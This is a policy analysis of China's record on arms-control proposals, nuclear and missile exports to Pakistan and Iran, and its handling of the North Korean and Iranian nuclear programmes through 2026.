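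According to the foreign ministry, the Wuhan Institute of Virology held eight training workshops on laboratory safety between 2017 and 2025. China was willing to have the institute teach foreigners but refused to let them audit it. The refusal doesn't show that the virus came from a laboratory, since a government might also want to hide its early mistakes, or might resent a demand aimed at China alone. A treaty that applied equally to American laboratories would remove the cause for resentment, but not the motive to hide a laboratory leak or early mistakes, which is likely to be strongest when an inspection is most needed.

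### Ending production for nuclear weapons

A treaty banning the production of fissile material (plutonium and highly enriched uranium) for weapons would have serious drawbacks for China. The United States and Russia made far more of it during the Cold War, and a ban on new production would preserve their lead. The treaty would also bring inspectors into enrichment and reprocessing plants.

In March 1995 a Canadian diplomat, Gerald Shannon, reported that the members of the Conference on Disarmament (CD) had agreed to negotiate an "internationally and effectively verifiable" ban on producing fissile material for weapons. They had not agreed whether it should cover existing stocks, so his report, known as the Shannon mandate, let countries raise the question during the talks. The CD set up a negotiating committee in 1998, but it met for only a few weeks. The CD has to renew such committees every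 year by consensus, and in 1999 it failed to do so.

China was a large part of the reason. It said it would negotiate on fissile material only if the CD also negotiated a treaty on weapons in space, while the United States would accept no more than discussions about space. The link, which lasted for several years, had a military logic, because if the United States built missile defences that relied on weapons in orbit, China might need more warheads to get through them, and so more plutonium. But the link also protected China from a treaty that would have limited its arsenal.

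In August 2003 China accepted a compromise, drafted by five ambassadors, under which the Conference on Disarmament would discuss space weapons without committing to negotiate. The United States did not accept it. In 2004 the Bush administration said it no longer thought a ban on fissile material production could be effectively verified, and in 2006 it proposed a treaty without inspections. For a time, therefore, China supported more verification than the United States did.

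The best test came in 2009, after President Obama had restored American support for a verifiable treaty. On 29 May the CD's members agreed on a programme of work that included negotiations on fissile material but only discussions on space. China could have blocked the programme but did not, although it had refused the same imbalance ten years earlier. Pakistan then prevented the CD from carrying out the programme and has opposed negotiations ever since, arguing that a ban on new production would lock in India's larger stock.

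China's consent in 2009 is fairly good evidence that it was willing to negotiate, because the talks had a real chance of starting. The evidence is weaker because Pakistan is a close partner of China, and Beijing may have foreseen Pakistan's objections. China would also have given up less by accepting the treaty then than it would now. Its existing stock of fissile material could supply several times as many warheads as it had in 2009, but the arsenal growth that the Pentagon forecasts would use up that stock.

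China still supports a treaty banning the production of fissile material on paper, but with conditions that make it unlikely. Its government says in the white paper that the Conference on Disarmament, where Pakistan has a veto, is the "only appropriate forum" and that all the main countries must take part. The UN General Assembly can start negotiations without consensus, as it did for the Arms Trade Treaty, so a government that badly wanted a production ban would have another way to pursue it. China could sensibly object that talks without Pakistan might well produce a treaty that Pakistan never joins, but it would lose little by agreeing to start them.

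### The moratorium China will not declare

Independent experts believe China stopped making highly enriched uranium for weapons in 1987 and plutonium in about 1991. It had produced the uranium at Lanzhou and Heping, and the plutonium at Jiuquan and Guangyuan. Chinese officials have confirmed the halt informally, but the government has never announced it. The United States, Russia, Britain and France have publicly said they no longer produce such material for weapons.

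In 2022 Chinese diplomats opposed a call for a moratorium on producing fissile material for weapons in the draft outcome of the NPT review conference, and the drafters removed it. China argues that a moratorium would lack a clear definition and verification, and would distract from the proposed treaty banning production. This argument is hard to reconcile with China's other policies. Its no-first-use pledge has no verification either, yet Beijing calls it the most practical form of openness. China also says it observes a moratorium on nuclear tests while it waits for the CTBT to take effect.

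The difference more likely lies in what China wants to do next. Until recently, a production moratorium would not have constrained China, but it still kept the option to produce. Now it is expanding its arsenal and building reactors that could supply the plutonium, and it no longer reports its civilian stock. Under a moratorium, China would have to give up that source of plutonium or break its commitment. Its refusal suggests that its support for the treaty depends partly on the treaty being unlikely to be concluded. The refusal does not show that China has resumed producing fissile material for weapons, and there is no public proof that it has.

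### Banning weapons in space

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons in orbit, but it does not ban conventional weapons there or attacks on satellites from the ground. On 11 January 2007 China launched a missile from the ground at one of its own old weather satellites, Fengyun-1C, about 860 kilometres up. The collision left more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track, many of which will stay in orbit for decades. China had given no warning, and took 12 days to confirm the test.

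On 12 February 2008, 13 months after the test, China and Russia presented a draft treaty on space weapons to the CD. Its parties would promise not to place weapons in space and not to use or threaten force against objects there. They could add verification later, in a separate protocol. China and Russia argued that verification would be difficult and expensive and that haggling over it could prevent any agreement. Their revised draft, submitted in June 2014, again left verification for later.

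The draft would not stop any country from developing, testing or stockpiling ground-based anti-satellite missiles. The 2014 version defines the use of force as an action against *another* country's space objects, so China could repeat its 2007 test without breaking the treaty. The United States rejected both versions, largely because of this gap and the lack of verification. It also had an interest in rejecting them, since the treaty would have ruled out American missile interceptors in orbit. Nine days after China and Russia presented their first draft, the United States also shot down one of its own satellites, a failing spy satellite, with a missile fired from a ship. It did so at a much lower altitude than in China's test, and most of the debris soon burned up.

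The draft treaty on space weapons would be difficult to verify even if everyone wanted verification. In January 2022 a Chinese satellite, Shijian-21, took hold of a dead Chinese navigation satellite and towed it out of the way. It could do the same to an American communications satellite. The treaty defines a space weapon as something specially built or converted to cause harm, so a tug like this would be legal until someone misused it. An inspector could not tell from looking at it what its owner intended.

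In December 2022, China voted against a narrower rule, an American proposal at the UN General Assembly that countries should not carry out destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. The proposal passed by 155 votes to nine. China objected that it did nothing about developing or possessing such weapons and that it favoured countries that had already tested them. The first objection applies equally to China's own draft treaty. The second implies that the proposal favoured China, which had tested such a weapon itself.

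China's space proposal is therefore good evidence of which American weapons worry Beijing, but it offers very little evidence that Beijing would accept limits. The proposal fits the weaker-party reading, because interceptors in orbit could threaten China's ability to retaliate. It fits the bad-faith reading equally well, because the draft would restrict a rival's plans without restricting China's proven weapon.

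### Which proposals would have cost China something?

| Proposal | What China would have given up | Inspections | Main opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC protocol | Secrecy at laboratories and biodefence sites | Yes, though China resisted the stronger ones | United States |
| Export system under the BWC | Little, and it would gain access to technology | No | Exporting countries |
| Tianjin guidelines | Almost nothing, since they are voluntary | No | United States, on mentioning them in the 2026 report |
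| Ban on fissile material production | New material for a growing arsenal | Yes | Pakistan |
| Ban on weapons in space | Its own future weapons in orbit | None in the draft | United States |

The two proposals that would constrain China most are also the two with inspections, and neither began as a Chinese draft. Other countries helped shape them in multilateral talks, and China gave conditional support. The texts that China wrote by itself or with Russia have been weaker on verification. The space treaty left it for later, and the draft on mutual no first use had none. China's working paper on biological verification is a partial exception, but the foreign ministry describes it as a call to discuss a mechanism. China has accepted inspections that other countries proposed, as it did with the CWC, but it has yet to propose a treaty whose text would let inspectors into its own military sites.

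## Nuclear and missile exports and the move to export controls

China's nuclear and missile exports are a more direct test of its promises than its proposals are, because it could stop exporting without anyone's consent, while a biological protocol or a space treaty needed other countries to agree. Exports also leave evidence in other countries, where Beijing cannot control it.

Shirley Kan's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (2015) is the fullest public collection of cases. Kan, an analyst who wrote for the US Congress, relied on unclassified intelligence reports, sanctions notices and press stories, many of which cite unnamed officials. Some cases are well documented, while others depend on a single leak.

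### Pakistan's bomb

The most serious transfer in the record dates from 1982. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who led Pakistan's work on enriching uranium, said that China gave his country 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. He said it also supplied 15 tons of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich, and the blueprint of a weapon China had already tested. In return, China received centrifuge technology that Khan had acquired in Europe.

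Khan's word alone is weak evidence, because he had sold nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya and had a strong motive to spread the blame. But in early 2004 American intelligence reportedly found that a bomb design he had sold to Libya was one that China had tested in 1966. This supports his story about the blueprint, though his claim about the uranium has no comparable support.

China broke no treaty in 1982, because it belonged to neither the NPT nor the IAEA. If the transfer happened as Khan described, China's leaders must have approved it, since no company could have given away the fissile material for two bombs without their approval.

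China was already a member of the NPT when a Chinese state company sold about 5,000 ring magnets to Khan's laboratory, which had no IAEA safeguards, in 1994 and 1995. The magnets help hold a spinning centrifuge rotor in place. The order was worth only about $70,000, so a manager might have approved it without asking the government, and the US government said it had no evidence that senior leaders knew. The United States decided against sanctions, and in May 1996 China promised to make only safeguarded nuclear transfers, which largely restated its existing duty under the NPT.

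The CIA still called China the "principal supplier" of Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme in the second half of 1996, after the pledge. It did not say publicly which goods it meant. China was also suspected of helping build an unsafeguarded plutonium reactor at Khushab and a plant to make heavy water for it. Clinton administration officials reportedly denied that China was involved in the heavy-water plant but admitted they did not know where the plant had come from.

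### What China promised about missiles

In November 1991 and February 1992, China tentatively promised to abide by the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), a set of voluntary 1987 guidelines against exporting missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. According to press reports, China delivered M-11 missiles to Pakistan in late 1992.

Beijing argued that the M-11 fell just short of the range limit. But a missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, and the guidelines cover any missile "inherently capable" of reaching the threshold. China accepted this interpretation in a joint statement with the United States in October 1994. Many observers think the delivery was partly retaliation for George H. W. Bush's September 1992 decision to sell fighter aircraft to Taiwan. That would mean Beijing knowingly went against the guidelines when it shipped the missiles.

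The Clinton administration did not conclude until 2000 that Chinese organisations had transferred complete M-11 missiles. A finding would have triggered sanctions on trade that American companies valued, so the delay may reflect reluctance to impose them as much as doubt about the evidence.

The two governments also never settled what China had promised. The MTCR has guidelines, which set out the policy, and an annex, which lists the goods it applies to. A 1996 State Department fact sheet said that China would follow both. Four years later, a Senate committee reported that the department had told Congress that China accepted only the guidelines. Accepting only the guidelines would commit China to restraint without specifying which goods it had to control.

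In November 2000 China said it had no intention of helping any country develop ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and promised to publish export rules "as soon as possible". In return, the United States waived its sanctions over the M-11s. Within months, according to a Washington Times story that Kan cites, a Chinese company had sent Pakistan 12 shipments of components for its Shaheen missiles. In September 2001 the United States sanctioned the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation and blocked satellite exports to China. China published the missile rules in August 2002, 21 months after its promise.

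China applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members have not admitted it. They had good reason to doubt a country whose companies were still supplying missile programmes. But keeping China out also meant it had no say in the rules it was supposed to follow. China's State Council Information Office now says only that China "maintains contacts" with the regime.

### The Chashma reactors

China openly acknowledges building Pakistan's Chashma power reactors, so the dispute over them is about export rules rather than hidden shipments. China began work on the first reactor in 1992, and the IAEA inspects it. However, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a group of exporting countries, agree not to supply a country that is not a recognised nuclear-weapon state unless *all* of its nuclear facilities are under safeguards. Pakistan does not meet this condition because its weapons plants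 are not under safeguards.

China stayed outside the NSG during the 1990s. In October 1997 it joined the Zangger Committee, which keeps a list of nuclear goods that members should export only under safeguards but does not require safeguards on the buyer's other nuclear facilities. China could therefore join the committee and keep building at Chashma.

China signed the contract for a second reactor at Chashma, Pakistan, on 5 May 2004, the same month that the Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted it with American support. The group's rules exempt contracts signed before a country joins. After China agreed in 2008 to build a third and a fourth reactor there, it claimed that a 2003 agreement with Pakistan covered them too. An American official said in 2011 that building them would be "inconsistent" with China's obligations to the group. China built both anyway, and promised two larger reactors in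 Karachi with a $6.5 billion loan.

China's claim relies on a very broad reading of the exemption, since almost any project could count as a prior commitment if a general agreement is enough. But the American complaint was awkward because in 2008 Washington had persuaded the NSG to exempt India, which, like Pakistan, has nuclear weapons outside the NPT. The United States had asked the other members to change the rule for India, while China reinterpreted the existing rule to cover Pakistan. China had little prospect of getting a similar exemption, because the NSG decides by consensus and the Obama administration had said it would oppose one.

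The reactors do not produce material for Pakistan's bombs as long as the safeguards work. They are evidence of how China treats a voluntary rule when an important partner wants something the rule forbids.

### Iran before and after 1997

In 1991 China supplied Iran with 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium, but the IAEA learned of this only in 2003. China had not yet joined the NPT, although it had pledged in 1984 to export nuclear goods only under safeguards. Iran was already a member and responsible for declaring the import. The shipment included uranium hexafluoride, and in 2006 diplomats said that Iran had used Chinese hexafluoride to speed up its first enrichment work.

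China also agreed to help Iran build a plant at Isfahan to convert uranium ore into uranium hexafluoride. The NPT allowed this, but before an October 1997 summit in Washington, China cancelled the plant and promised to start no new nuclear projects with Iran. President Clinton in turn agreed to implement the 1985 agreement that would let China buy American reactors.

The cancellation is the best example of restraint in China's export record, because Beijing gave up business that no treaty prohibited. It did less to stop Iran than Washington had hoped, since Iran already had Chinese design information and finished the plant itself.

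The CIA at first reported that the promise seemed to be holding. It dropped this judgement in early 2001, and in 2003 its director, George Tenet, warned that Chinese firms "may be backing away" from the commitment. Later cases mostly involve companies and single orders. In 2007 a firm in Dalian supplied Iran's nuclear programme with graphite, tungsten and special steel. In 2009 a Shanghai company used an agent in Taiwan to order 108 Swiss pressure gauges for Iran, of a type suited to centrifuges. When the IAEA investigated a shipment of French-made valves in 2010, the Chinese company involved denied the story.

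The best-known supplier is Li Fangwei, a businessman from Dalian also known as Karl Lee, whom American officials accuse of selling Iran missile parts and materials through a changing set of front companies. Prosecutors in Manhattan charged him in 2009. Federal prosecutors also charged him in 2014, and the State Department offered up to $5 million for help in arresting him. That year, a House of Representatives committee asked the Defense Intelligence Agency to report on China's support for his "repeated transfers" to Iran. The committee assumed that the Chinese government supported him, but the public evidence mainly shows that the government did not stop him.

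### Which transfers broke a rule?

| Transfer | What bound China at the time | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb design and uranium to Pakistan, 1982 | Nothing | Khan's account, partly supported by the design found in Libya |
| Uranium to Iran, 1991 | Its own 1984 pledge | IAEA investigation |
| M-11 missiles to Pakistan, about 1992 | A political pledge whose meaning was in dispute | American intelligence finding in 2000 |
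| Ring magnets to Pakistan, 1994–95 | The NPT | American intelligence |
| Missile components to Pakistan, 2001 | The pledge of November 2000 | Press report and American sanctions |
| Third and fourth Chashma reactors | NSG guidelines, which are voluntary | China acknowledges the deal |
| Metals for Iran's nuclear programme, 2007 | The NPT and UN sanctions | American investigators |

The worst transfer, in 1982, came before any rule applied, so critics are wrong to cite it as a broken promise. Later transfers involved progressively less dangerous goods, and there is no public evidence that China gave anyone another bomb design or more weapons-grade uranium after it joined the NPT. The M-11 missiles are a much better example of a broken promise, because China had promised restraint less than two years earlier and is unlikely to have exported complete missiles by accident.

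According to a May 2026 Congressional Research Service report quoted in The Washington Times (2026), China's government has halted its direct involvement in nuclear-related proliferation and in transfers of complete missile systems, but "Chinese entities" have continued to supply nuclear and missile programmes. The United States has repeatedly complained about weaknesses in China's export controls.

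### From pledges to law

In the early 1990s, China had few published rules that officials could use to stop a company from selling centrifuge parts. It began introducing chemical controls in 1993, then added nuclear export rules in September 1997, rules on dual-use nuclear goods (those with both civilian and military uses) in June 1998, missile rules in August 2002 and biological rules in October 2002. In December 2003 the government said its control lists were almost the same as those of the main supplier groups. During the negotiations on biological weapons, China had wanted to abolish one of these groups, the Australia Group.

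The Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020, brought these rules under one statute. Its "catch-all" clause requires exporters to get a licence even for an unlisted product if they know, or should know, that it may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction or the means to deliver them. The law also lets China retaliate against countries that it thinks abuse export controls. Regulations and a single control list for dual-use goods followed in December 2024.

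China's State Council Information Office says officials "promptly investigate and deal with violations", but its account of the export control system does not name any company they have punished for supplying a weapons programme.

### What moved Beijing?

The dates are consistent with Medeiros's argument that American sanctions and rewards did much to restrain Chinese exports. The United States lifted sanctions on Chinese companies soon after China's missile promise of February 1992, and again after the 1994 joint statement. China made its 1996 nuclear pledge while Washington was deciding whether to impose sanctions over the magnets. It joined the Zangger Committee 13 days before the 1997 summit, and issued its biological rules 11 days before another summit in October 2002.

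Timing can mislead, though, because governments like to save good news for summits, as Beijing probably did with its NPT decision in 1991. The argument is strongest for the 1997 Iran promise, in which China gave up lawful business and received something specific in return. It is also strong for the 2000 missile pledge, which China exchanged for a waiver. It is weaker for the Zangger Committee, because joining required little of China and its new nuclear export rules were already in place.

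China's concern for its reputation probably helped, but does not explain the pattern well by itself. Beijing expanded reactor sales to Pakistan despite public criticism, but ended nuclear cooperation with Iran when Washington offered a reward.

Chinese specialists clearly influenced the content of the rules. Officials who had learned how the supplier groups worked were able to turn long foreign lists of valves, alloys and chemicals into regulations that customs officers could apply. But China issued the 2002 missile rules only after new American sanctions, which suggests that the specialists had more influence over the content of the rules than over when China adopted them.

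American pressure for nonproliferation explains the 2020 law much less well. By then, Washington was restricting technology exports to China, and Beijing wanted a way to retaliate. China has since used its controls to restrict exports of rare earths, the metals that foreign manufacturers need for magnets and motors, and has required buyers to explain how they will use them. Because China can check what a foreign factory does with a few kilograms of metal, it is harder for Beijing to blame weak administration when thousands of tonnes of a missile ingredient reach Iran.

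### Propellant for Iran's missiles

Most of Iran's solid-fuelled missiles burn a mixture that is about 70% ammonium perchlorate. The MTCR controls this chemical, but factories can make it from sodium perchlorate, which Chinese law does not control, according to *Suspected Chemical Shipments From China to Iran Raise Concerns* (Morgan, 2026). Sodium perchlorate has legitimate uses in fireworks and flares, but Andrea Sella, a chemist at University College London, told CNN that it had very few large-scale uses other than rocket propellant.

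In January and February 2025, two Iranian ships took about 1,000 tonnes of perchlorate from China to the port of Bandar Abbas. European intelligence sources thought this was enough for 200 to 260 missiles. The United States sanctioned three Chinese companies in April 2025. In the same month, an explosion devastated part of the port. Independent experts blamed badly stored perchlorate, but Iran denies this. About 2,000 tonnes more began arriving on 29 September, after Iran had used or lost many of its missiles in a war with Israel. At the same rate, that would be enough for another 400 to 520 missiles.

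The second wave arrived just after Britain, France and Germany had triggered the return of UN sanctions on Iran. Sharifi explains in *Sanctions Gray Area Helping Iran To Replenish Missile Stockpile* that the sanctions ban ammonium perchlorate but may not explicitly list sodium perchlorate. China also denies that the sanctions were validly reimposed.

The evidence for further shipments in 2026 is weaker. At least five Iranian-operated ships left the Chinese port of Gaolan between February and early April, around the start of the American and Israeli war with Iran. Yan (2026), in *China Fuelling Iran's Ballistic Missiles*, reported that four had docked in Iran and that they were "believed to be carrying" sodium perchlorate. But The Maritime Executive's *Two Iranian Boxships Under Way With Suspected Rocket Fuel Cargoes* (2026) notes that the first press report on two of the ships gave no proof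 of their cargo and relied on their past movements and the sanctions on them. A ship's route is very weak evidence of its cargo, because such ships can carry more than 5,000 containers and the entire delivery of early 2025 filled only 58.

Customs records are better evidence. The Times of Israel's *China sent Iran 1,300 shipments of drone, missile components this year* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation of Iranian customs data for the first half of 2026. The data listed about 1,300 air shipments of goods such as satellite navigation devices, electric motors and aircraft engine parts. A motor can be used in a drone or a washing machine, but these shipments were for Iran's Defence Ministry and some were recorded as defence imports, which makes an innocent explanation much less plausible.

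American officials have responded with sanctions. On 29 September they targeted 13 more people and organisations, some of them in China and Hong Kong (Shalal, *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons procurement*, 2026). The Treasury described one man on the list as the Iranian Defence Ministry's representative in Beijing, responsible for buying both finished weapons and components (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *OFAC Expands Operation Economic Outcast With Actions Targeting Iranian Procurement*, 2026).

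China denies wrongdoing. According to Iran International, its foreign ministry told CNN in 2025 that it was not familiar with the reported perchlorate shipments and that China had "consistently implemented export controls on dual-use items". Beijing has also called its trade in the chemical "normal commercial activity". When Washington sanctioned three Chinese firms in May 2026, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China requires its companies to obey the law and would protect their legitimate interests, according to Al-Monitor's *China opposes US sanctions over Iran, pledges to protect firms* (2026). China considers sanctions without the Security Council's approval illegal.

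China has largely refrained from selling finished weapons directly to Iran since the mid-2000s, according to *Enabling Iran* (2026), a timeline by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Congress created the commission to examine the security risks of trade with China. The timeline also includes President Trump's statement in July that Xi had promised him not to give or sell weapons to Iran, and that this covered Chinese companies. Four days later, it notes, Reuters reported that Iran expected to receive 300 to 400 Chinese-made shoulder-fired missile launchers within weeks through an intermediary in Hong Kong. The timeline does not record a delivery.

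### Policy, weak enforcement or tolerance?

To judge a Chinese export, a foreign government needs to know whether Beijing ordered it, knowingly allowed it, or failed to notice it. The M-11s and the Chashma reactors were state policy. The ring magnets may have been an enforcement failure, since China had few detailed rules in 1995 and the order was tiny. In 2004 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency said that "in some cases" Chinese companies were helping nuclear and missile programmes in Pakistan and Iran without the government's knowledge, which implies that in other cases it knew.

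The best way to tell whether a government missed an illegal export or tolerated it is to look at what happens after someone complains. China's customs service could easily miss one crate of gauges, but China could not have overlooked Li Fangwei once American prosecutors had charged him by name and described his companies. China had no duty to hand him over, because it has no extradition treaty with the United States, but it could have prosecuted him under its own rules.

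Beijing also appears to tolerate the perchlorate trade. It has known of the accusations since early 2025, and the catch-all clause lets it stop sales of an unlisted chemical to a missile programme. It has not announced any investigation of its own, though it could reasonably say that American officials have not shown it proof for every ship.

The bad-faith reading fits the trade with Iran in 2025 and 2026 well, since sales continued despite China's tighter rules. It does not explain why China cancelled the Isfahan project or stopped exporting complete missiles. The cost reading explains more of the record. In 1997 China could gain American reactors by disappointing Iran, whereas in 2026 Washington relied mostly on further sanctions, and China was buying most of Iran's oil. The learning reading fits the record least well, because Chinese officials now have the laws and expertise to stop shipments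 to Iran but have not used them.

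## China and the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran

China can influence the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran because it can veto UN sanctions and both countries depend heavily on trade with it. China accounted for 98.2% of North Korea's recorded trade in 2025, according to a South Korean agency's figure in *Kim Jong Un and Xi Jinping hold talks in Beijing*. How China uses this influence shows whether it will help make other governments keep to the rules.

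One explanation of this record is that China supports nonproliferation until enforcing it would risk destabilising a neighbour or help the United States. Another is that China objects to coercion in principle. The two are hard to tell apart because it is usually the United States that asks for coercion.

### The Six-Party Talks

North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT. That August, China began hosting the Six-Party Talks in Beijing, with the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. Chinese diplomats drafted the joint statement of September 2005, in which North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and return to the treaty. In 2007, North Korea shut down the Yongbyon reactor, its source of plutonium, in exchange for fuel oil.

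The talks stalled in December 2008 because North Korea would not agree in writing to let inspectors take samples. It walked out the following April, after the Security Council condemned a rocket launch.

Hosting the talks brought China prestige and required little sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of a commitment to enforcement. China's vote for UN sanctions five days after North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, is better evidence, because it meant penalising a neighbour China had fought for in the Korean War.

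### Sanctions that China voted for

China voted for every round of UN sanctions on North Korea from 2006 to 2017. The early rounds mostly covered weapons and luxury goods. The 2016 and 2017 rounds eventually banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped its oil imports. China's relations with North Korea cooled as a result, according to KBIA's *Xi gives North Korea's Kim lavish welcome in Beijing, pledges closer ties* (2026).

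According to Chinese customs figures, China's imports from North Korea fell by 88% in 2018. But a UN panel of experts monitoring violations found that some of the trade had moved offshore. In early 2020 it reported one government's estimate that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal in the first eight months of 2019, mostly by loading it onto Chinese barges at sea. Chinese officials could hardly have missed that much coal. At that rate, the smuggling came to about a quarter of the roughly 22.5 million tonnes a year that China had imported in 2016. The UN ban on North Korean coal therefore still cost North Korea a lot of export income, even though China enforced it badly.

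The UN sanctions on North Korea are the strongest evidence that China will enforce rules on a partner. However, in 2017 President Trump was threatening North Korea with war and Chinese banks with American sanctions, so Beijing may have seen UN sanctions as the least harmful option.

China says that it still observes the sanctions. Chung Eun-yi of the Korea Institute for National Unification said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Kim's Beijing visit was a balancing act between China and Russia* that Chinese officials have repeated this for years, but are now "opening the back door". In December 2025, KBS World reported that another South Korean academic, Park Jong-chol, said China lets North Korean workers stay in its border areas and lets vehicles and heavy equipment cross into North Korea. If Park is right, China is violating a resolution it voted for in December 2017, which required the workers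 to leave within two years and banned exports of vehicles and industrial machinery to North Korea.

Trade between China and North Korea reached $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026, up 17.9% on a year earlier, according to CNA's *What Kim's state visit reveals about China's evolving priorities on North Korea* (2026). These totals can't show whether China is enforcing sanctions, because much of the trade is legal and customs figures leave out smuggling.

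### From votes to vetoes

In the December 2017 resolution, the Security Council also said it would restrict North Korea's oil further if the country launched another intercontinental missile. North Korea resumed such launches in early 2022. That May, the United States proposed cutting the oil caps by a quarter. All 13 other members of the Council voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed it. China argued that more sanctions would not solve the problem. That may have been right, but China had already agreed to further oil restrictions if North Korea launched another such missile.

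In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, and China abstained. The panel could not punish anyone, so an objection to coercion does not explain why China didn't support it. But the abstention is weak evidence about China's intentions, because Russia's veto would have ended the panel however China voted.

China's language on denuclearisation has also changed. Its 2005 white paper supported a Korean Peninsula free of nuclear weapons. In the 2025 paper, the State Council Information Office does not mention denuclearisation and asks "relevant parties" to give up "aggressive deterrence and coercion". According to WKYU's *China re‑centers North Korea ties as nuclear silence reshapes balance* (2026), China still backed denuclearisation in 2023 as part of a "dual-track" plan that included a permanent peace settlement, but had largely dropped the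 plan by 2024.

In May 2026 the White House said that Xi and Trump shared the goal of denuclearising North Korea. China's foreign ministry spokesman would not confirm this and said only that China was working "in our own way" for a political settlement, according to Anadolu's *China seeks 'political settlement' of North Korea's nuclear issue* (2026). Xi did not mention denuclearisation in public when he visited Pyongyang in June. Neither government mentioned the nuclear issue in its account of Kim Jong Un's state visit to Beijing in December.

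Tong Zhao told WKYU that China had made "a very significant policy change" by tacitly accepting a nuclear North Korea. A senior South Korean official disagreed in The Korea Times' *China does not recognize North Korea as nuclear power* (2026), saying that China has never called North Korea a nuclear-weapon state and that Xi called for adherence to the NPT in November. In ABC Color's *Xi elude la desnuclearización en su viaje a Pionyang* (2026), the Chinese scholar Zheng Jiyong describes China's policy as "stabilisation first, denuclearisation later". Zheng says Beijing does not want other countries to treat North Korea's arsenal as normal, but fears regional escalation more.

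These views are closer than they sound, because China can refuse to recognise North Korea's arsenal formally and still have stopped trying to remove it. The official in Seoul also has a reason to be optimistic in public, since his government wants Beijing's help. He admitted that North Korea could take China's silence as approval.

The silence also has a downside for China. The Korea Herald's *Summit shows China more focused on countering US influence* explains that Beijing used to support denuclearisation partly because it feared that South Korea and Japan would build nuclear weapons. Experts quoted there think China now worries more about American influence, and about losing its own influence over North Korea to Russia.

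### The 2015 deal with Iran

China also used to help pressure Iran. In February 2006 it voted with the majority of the IAEA's board to report Iran to the Security Council, and it voted for four rounds of UN sanctions between 2006 and 2010. In 2012, when foreign banks risked penalties under American law for handling payments for Iranian oil, China's imports of that oil fell by about a fifth.

China was one of the six powers that reached the 2015 nuclear deal, under which Iran limited its uranium enrichment and accepted closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. China's most useful contribution was helping to redesign an unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak, which as originally designed could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. Iran removed the vessel meant to hold the reactor's core and filled it with concrete. China and the United States then jointly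 led the group overseeing the redesign, which was intended to make the reactor produce far less plutonium, and a Chinese state company signed a contract for some of the work in 2017.

This was practical help with enforcement, and it also benefited China commercially. It shows that China was willing to help Washington get something it badly wanted, at least when the method was negotiation.

Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly found that Iran was keeping to its limits. The United States then threatened to penalise anyone who bought Iranian oil. China called these sanctions illegal and kept buying, and by the mid-2020s it was taking around 90% of Iran's oil exports. Sellers often relabelled the oil as coming from another country.

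China's purchases of Iranian oil broke American sanctions but no UN sanctions then in force, so they are poor evidence that China ignores international rules. China's response to Iran's breaches of the nuclear deal is more revealing. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in 2019 and later enriched uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% typically used in weapons. China could have made its oil purchases conditional on Iran's return to the limits, but never publicly did so.

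### The return of UN sanctions

In 2015, China voted for the Security Council resolution that endorsed the Iran nuclear deal. The resolution included an unusual procedure called "snapback". If a party to the deal reported a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a new resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto such a resolution, so China and Russia could not stop the sanctions from returning by themselves.

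Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran in August 2025. China and Russia proposed a six-month delay, but only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted for it. The sanctions returned in late September, and China refused to recognise them.

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, argues that the 2015 resolution expired on 18 October 2025 and that the Council's involvement ended with it, according to China Daily's *China, Russia veto Iran sanctions panel extension at UN* (2026). This argument is not enough on its own, because the 30-day snapback period had ended three weeks earlier. China also needs its other argument, that the Europeans had no right to trigger snapback because they had not kept their promises or followed the deal's procedure for disputes. That argument has some force, since the United States had wrecked the deal and European companies had largely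 stopped trading with Iran. But the three European governments were still parties to the deal, and they used a procedure that China had accepted.

China has since tried to block implementation of the sanctions. In March 2026, China and Russia failed to block a Security Council discussion of the committee that oversees the sanctions, according to Nation Thailand's *US clashes with China and Russia at UN over Iran nuclear issue* (2026). In September, they vetoed the renewal of the committee's panel of experts.

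### The 2026 war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, during negotiations. Fu called Washington the instigator of the nuclear crisis. In April, China and Russia vetoed Bahrain's draft resolution on protecting commercial ships in the Strait of Hormuz, which Iran had effectively closed. Fu said that adopting it while the United States was threatening Iran's survival would send the wrong message, according to Mint's *China Vetoes UN Security Council Draft Resolution On Strait Of Hormuz*.

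China also wanted the strait open. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat holds talks with Iranian FM* (2026) reported that in September China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, urged all parties to reopen it and asked Iran and the United States to return to the memorandum they had signed in June. The memorandum had quickly broken down over control of the strait. Qatar and Pakistan, rather than China, led the mediation, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026).

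By then Iran was believed to have more than 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further, and it was refusing to give the IAEA access. The agency said it had no credible evidence of a coordinated weapons programme. China has said far more in public about American conduct than about Iran's refusal. *China calls for political settlement of Iranian nuclear issue* (蔺, 2026) reports that a Chinese envoy told the Council in September that the parties should renounce force, and criticised the American withdrawal from the 2015 deal, the "maximum pressure" policy and the attack during negotiations.

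### Interests or principle?

China's objections to the war fit both explanations. A government that opposes coercion on principle would condemn an attack during negotiations, and so would one that wanted to protect a partner or embarrass the United States. Other episodes are more useful for distinguishing between the two explanations.

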